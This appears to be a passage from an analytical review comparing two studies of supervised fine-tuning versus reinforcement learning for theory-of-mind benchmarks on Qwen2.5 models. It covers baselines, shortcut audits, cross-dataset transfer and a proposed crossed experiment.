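Zhong and colleagues sampled about 2,800 of OpenToM's more than 20,000 questions and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on them for two epochs. For RL they used GRPO with eight answers per question. They left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which they found unnecessary for these tasks. These are the 7B model's scores:

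| OpenToM questions | Untrained | After SFT | After RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, whether the object is still in its first place | 49% | 99% | 98% |
| First order, exactly where the object is | 48% | 96% | 97% |
| First order, needing a further step | 55% | 90% | 90% |
| Second order, whether the object is still in its first place | 51% | 85% | 91% |
| Second order, exactly where the object is | 33% | 68% | 85% |
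| Second order, needing a further step | 53% | 79% | 87% |
| A character's attitude | 36% | 65% | 76% |
| Average | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |

RL and SFT do equally well on first-order questions. RL's 6-point lead comes entirely from second-order questions and questions about attitude. If each group has about 100 questions, the lead is a little over three standard errors. The 3B model shows the same pattern, with 77.4% after SFT and 83.0% after RL.

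Two methods that rely on prompting alone improved an untrained 7B model's answers much less. SimToM, which first has the model retell the story from one character's point of view, reached 49.7%. AutoToM, which has the model propose possible mental states and score each against the story, reached 56.9%.

On ToMATO, the 7B model went from 67.5% to 87.9% with SFT and 90.0% with RL. Zhong and colleagues argue that RL helps more with questions about attitudes, desires and intentions than with questions that need only tracking. Their scores support this only weakly. RL's biggest lead on OpenToM, 17 points, is on questions about an object's exact location, which need only tracking. On ToMATO, RL leads SFT by 3.6 points on intention and 3.3 on desire, but also by 2.8 on knowledge, and it trails by 1.2 on emotion.

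The learning rates may explain some of RL's lead. Zhong and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for RL than for SFT, while Lu and colleagues did the reverse, and each team found an advantage for the method with the higher rate. In the Zhong study, SFT clearly worked on the first-order questions despite its low rate, but the harder ones may have needed more training. Comparing the two methods, each at its own best rate, would settle this.

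### The untrained model's low scores

RL added 43 points to the 7B model's average on OpenToM, but the untrained score of 46.4% looks too low. Sarangi and Salam tested the same model on two of the same types of question, with longer stories:

| Exactly where the object is | Untrained, Zhong and colleagues | Untrained, Sarangi and Salam | After RL on OpenToM, Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
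| First order | 48% | 79% | 97% |
| Second order | 33% | 44% | 85% |

The 31-point gap at first order is nearly five standard errors. Step-by-step prompting can't explain it, because the untrained model scored 76% in Sarangi and Salam's study even when it answered directly. Other parts of the set-up must matter, such as how the prompt describes the task or how strictly the program compares the answer with the key. The untrained model also did no better than guessing when asked whether an object was still in its original place. A model that can usually name the exact place should find that question easy.

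Zhong and colleagues don't print the prompt they gave the untrained model, but they list ratings of its reasoning traces beside the 46.4%, which suggests that the model reasoned before answering.

Using Sarangi and Salam's untrained scores as the baseline, the gain from training on OpenToM is about 18 points on first-order location questions instead of 49, and about 41 points on second-order location questions instead of 52. This comparison is rough because the two teams sampled different questions. The second-order gain is still too large for a change of prompt to explain easily, but much of the first-order gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

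Zhong and colleagues don't describe a split by story, so the model may have seen the test stories during training, as with Lu and colleagues' ExploreToM test. Any overlap could raise the OpenToM scores for both RL and SFT, but not the scores on other datasets.

### Video and new settings

Zhong and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5 that can process video. MMToM and MuMA-ToM, which passed the audit too, combine a video of people's actions with a written description and questions about their mental states.

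| Test | Untrained | After SFT | After RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM, text only | 39.4% | 73.0% | 78.5% |
| MMToM, text and video | 45.0% | 74.3% | 83.3% |
| MuMA-ToM, text and video | 43.3% | 75.2% | 81.1% |

Adding the video raises the RL model's score on MMToM by about 5 points and the SFT model's by only about 1. Averaged over the two benchmarks with video, RL leads SFT by 7.5 points. (In one passage Zhong and colleagues put this lead at 10.55 points, which their own table doesn't support.)

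MMToM's ordinary scenes take place in an apartment. To see whether the models depended on that setting, Zhong and colleagues tested them in five others: Andersen's fairy tales, ancient Egypt, outer space, the Wild West and a medieval castle.

| | Apartment | Average of the five new settings | Gain over the untrained model, apartment | Gain, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 47.8% | | |
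| After SFT | 74.3% | 67.0% | 29.3 | 19.2 |
| After RL with reasoning | 83.3% | 80.9% | 38.3 | 33.1 |

The published SFT average is 68.99%, but the five scores it summarizes average 66.99%, which is also consistent with the published drop of 7.31 points.

RL keeps 86% of its gain in the new settings, while SFT keeps 66%. The pattern is similar for OpenToM stories moved to a hospital, a museum and an airport, where RL lost about one point and SFT lost about seven. RL therefore held up better than SFT in unfamiliar settings on two datasets, one of which includes video.

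Changing a story's setting, like rewording it, still tests the model on problems similar to its training data, because the question types and the way scenes are built stay the same.

### From OpenToM to ToMATO and ExploreToM

A harder test of the model trained on OpenToM is to use datasets by other authors. Zhong and colleagues used ToMATO, whose questions are about conversations, and ExploreToM. For comparison, the last row gives the scores of models trained on data from the same source as each test.

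| 7B model | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| SFT on OpenToM | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| RL with reasoning on OpenToM | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| RL with reasoning on the test's own source | 90.0% | 94.3% |

RL on OpenToM improves both scores. To see how much of the possible gain carries over, we can divide the gain from OpenToM by the gain from training on the test's own source:

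ToMATO: (70.4 − 67.5) / (90.0 − 67.5) ≈ 0.13

ExploreToM: (71.0 − 62.0) / (94.3 − 62.0) ≈ 0.28

About an eighth of the possible gain carries over to ToMATO, and a little over a quarter to ExploreToM. Most of what a model learns from a dataset is specific to that dataset, even when it has passed the audit.

The ToMATO result is the cleaner of the two because ToMATO passed the audit and looks very different from OpenToM, but the gain is small, at 2.9 points. The percentages Zhong and colleagues publish for ToMATO are consistent with a test of about 2,160 questions. At that size, the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gain is about two standard errors and just reaches statistical significance.

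That calculation accounts only for the choice of test questions. A new training run could also change the result, and a different prompt certainly could. Qwen3-8B's score on ToMATO differed by nearly 6 points depending on whether Gong and colleagues turned its thinking on or off.

Zhong and colleagues say their results are all averages of three runs. But the RL model's main scores on ToMATO all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, such as 381 out of 424 on knowledge questions. An average of three runs would usually fall between whole numbers, so at least some of these scores may come from a single run. Publishing each run's score would show whether this is so and how much the results vary.

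The gain of 9 points on ExploreToM is larger, but ExploreToM failed the audit. Two simple rules correctly answer about 87% of its questions about places, so a model could gain 9 points without getting any better at reasoning about beliefs. Both OpenToM and ExploreToM often require the name of a place as the answer. A model might therefore do better on ExploreToM just because it has practised finding a place in the story and giving its name in the expected form, especially when the story has only one room.

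The low untrained score is less of a concern here because Sarangi and Salam got 60.5% and 57.5% from the same untrained model on ExploreToM, slightly below the 62.0% that Zhong and colleagues report. Scoring the container questions where the last-container rule fails would show what makes up the 9 points.

The comparison with SFT is easier to interpret on ToMATO, where SFT on OpenToM lowered the score by 10.7 points, more than seven standard errors. RL therefore leads SFT on this test mostly because SFT made the model worse. The SFT model may have stopped reasoning before it answers, or it may give OpenToM-style answers where ToMATO expects one of four options. Counting its unusable answers would help distinguish these explanations.

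Zhong and colleagues write in an appendix that the datasets differ in their stories, question templates and labels, so these scores don't measure the transfer of theory of mind alone. The experiment also leaves out questions above second order.

### The two studies side by side

Zhong and colleagues and Sarangi and Salam both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for the format and the final answer, but almost everything else was different:

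| | Zhong and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenToM | Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and mixes of them |
| Result of the shortcut audit | Passed | All three failed |
| Training questions | About 2,800 | 900 per dataset, up to 2,700 |
| Algorithm | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0000005 |
| Epochs | 2 | Up to 10 |
| Answers sampled in training | About 45,000 | Up to 72,000 per dataset |
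| Reward for format and for a correct answer | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 |
| Prompt for the untrained model | Not printed | Direct and step by step |
| Datasets held out entirely | ToMATO, ExploreToM | OpenToM, and any training source left out of the mix |
| Largest gain on an audited held-out dataset | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |

The last row shows that part of the disagreement is about how to describe similar numbers. Zhong and colleagues count a 2.9-point gain on ToMATO as generalization, while Sarangi and Salam count a 2.6-point gain on OpenToM as no significant improvement. Both descriptions are defensible, since the OpenToM test was much smaller and 2.6 points is within its margin of error.

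If we set ToMATO aside, the positive case for transfer between datasets rests on ExploreToM, and the two studies really do differ there. Sarangi and Salam's models also took the ExploreToM test after training on other datasets:

| Trained on | Change on ExploreToM |
|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | −0.6 |
| FANToM | −3.1 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | +2.0 |
| OpenToM (Zhong and colleagues) | +9.0 |

### Which differences could explain the results

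Training method alone is unlikely to explain why one study found transfer and the other didn't. The learning rate in one study was 40 times that in the other, and a higher rate changes a model more, but the two methods gave similar results on the same data. When each team trained a 7B model on ExploreToM, its accuracy on new ExploreToM questions rose by 28 points in one study and 32 in the other, and its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 7 or 8 points in both.

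Zhong and colleagues also tried DAPO and GSPO, two newer variants of GRPO. On OpenToM, DAPO scored 90.8% and GSPO 89.7%, compared with 89.1% for GRPO. On ToMATO, both were within about a point of GRPO. Zhong and colleagues report that the scale of the reward made no significant difference, but they don't report how DAPO and GSPO affect transfer.

The number of training questions probably doesn't explain the disagreement either. When Sarangi and Salam trained their model on all three datasets, they used 2,700 questions, almost as many as Zhong and colleagues, but the model's score on OpenToM rose only from 59.2% to 59.4%.

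The remaining possible explanations are the training data and the choice of test. Zhong and colleagues favour the training data. They also use it to explain why they disagree with Lu and colleagues, who found that SFT usually did as well as RL or better. When Zhong and colleagues trained on ExploreToM, they also found no advantage for RL.

The ExploreToM figures above fit that explanation, because OpenToM is the only audited training set in the table and the only one that led to a clear gain. But OpenToM also differs from Hi-ToM and FANToM in answer format. In Sarangi and Salam's study, the model learned to choose among 15 options on Hi-ToM and between two on FANToM, while ExploreToM questions often require the name of a place. The gain from OpenToM could come more from its answer format than from the absence of shortcuts.

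The choice of test could also matter because transfer may not be equal in both directions. OpenToM has its own conventions about when a container counts as fuller or more accessible, and a model that has never trained on OpenToM has to guess them. Training on OpenToM could therefore help on ExploreToM even if training on ExploreToM didn't improve results on OpenToM. This can't be the whole explanation, since Sarangi and Salam also found no improvement on OpenToM's second-order location questions, which don't depend on those conventions.

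The studies may also disagree because of when the models were tested, since Sarangi and Salam describe unpredictable gains in their revised paper. Zhong and colleagues' RL model improved on both of its held-out datasets at once, a pattern Sarangi and Salam didn't find. Testing Zhong and colleagues' model at regular intervals during training would show whether both gains were steady or happened to coincide at the end.

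### An experiment that crosses data and method

Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same model on both kinds of data with each team's method, meaning its algorithm, learning rate and number of epochs. One training set would combine OpenToM and ToMATO, and the other would combine Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, with the same number of questions in each. With three random seeds for each of the four combinations of data and method, this would take 12 training runs.

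The tests would have to come from datasets outside both training sets, such as BigToM and ToMBench, after an audit for shortcuts. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains on these tests:

| If transfer depends on | Audited data, GRPO method | Audited data, REINFORCE++ method | Flagged data, GRPO method | Flagged data, REINFORCE++ method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Gain | Gain | No gain | No gain |
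| The method | Gain | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| Both together | Gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| The choice of test | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |

Suppose the untrained model scores 60% and the four combinations score 66%, 65%, 61% and 60%, in the order of the table. (These numbers are invented.) Averaging over the methods gives the effect of the data:

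(66 + 65) / 2 − (61 + 60) / 2 = 5 points

Averaging over the data gives the effect of the method:

(66 + 61) / 2 − (65 + 60) / 2 = 1 point

The first row of the table would then be right. The estimate of each effect uses all 12 runs, so the experiment needs fewer runs than two separate comparisons of the same precision.

The untrained model should get the same prompt as the others. A fifth group of runs, rewarded only for the format, would serve as a control. The tests need a few thousand questions to detect gains of about 3 points.

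Another check would take less compute because it needs no training. Zhong and colleagues already have a 7B model trained on ToMATO and could test it on the OpenToM questions that Sarangi and Salam used. A clear gain would show that training on another dataset can improve OpenToM scores, so the flat results of the earlier study would be due to its training data or method. Sarangi and Salam could likewise test their seven models on ToMATO. If those models also gained about 3 points, little of the difference between the studies would remain.

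### Wider training data

Combining more datasets can make a shortcut less useful, because a rule that works on one dataset may fail on another. But Sarangi and Salam's mix of three datasets didn't help on OpenToM, perhaps because the datasets look so different that a model can tell them apart and learn a separate rule for each.

Hou and colleagues object to training on evaluation benchmarks, so they instead used ToM-Synth, a synthetic dataset built from 6,912 structured social units. Even with that many units, the data could contain shortcuts, because assembling them all in the same way can leave the same regularity in thousands of stories. Such data therefore needs to be checked for shortcuts as much as ToMi or Hi-ToM does.

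The content of the stories matters as well as their number. Zhong and colleagues print two second-order examples from OpenToM. In one, Joseph comes back into the room in time to see Sergio move a banana from a cupboard to the kitchen storage. The question is whether Joseph thinks that Sergio thinks the banana is still in the cupboard. In the other, Lorenzo watches James throw a plum away, and the question has the same form. The answer to both questions is "no".

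A model can be rewarded for answering these questions correctly without the reasoning about nested beliefs that they seem to require. The banana has left the cupboard, and Joseph and Sergio both know it, so a model that ignored either person, or both, would still be right. Two examples don't show how common such questions are in OpenToM, and the audit found no simple rule that works on the whole dataset.

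A small change makes the question harder to avoid. Suppose Sergio puts the banana in the kitchen storage and leaves, and Joseph then watches Ana move it to a basket. Joseph thinks the banana is in the basket, but he thinks Sergio thinks it is in the storage. A model that ignores Sergio now gets the wrong answer, because it doesn't separate Joseph's own belief from the one he attributes to Sergio. It could still answer correctly by ignoring Joseph and tracking only Sergio's belief, so a training set also needs stories in which Joseph is wrong about what Sergio knows, for example because Sergio secretly watched Ana through a window.

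Both studies used Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024. Zhong and colleagues point out that their model had probably not trained on worked examples of reasoning about minds before RL began, and they leave open what effect such examples would have. Newer small models such as Qwen3-8B already have a trained thinking mode. They might gain less from this kind of RL because they already reason in writing, or transfer more because they have better reasoning to reinforce. Adding Qwen3-8B to the crossed experiment would double the number of runs and show whether the answer depends on the starting model.
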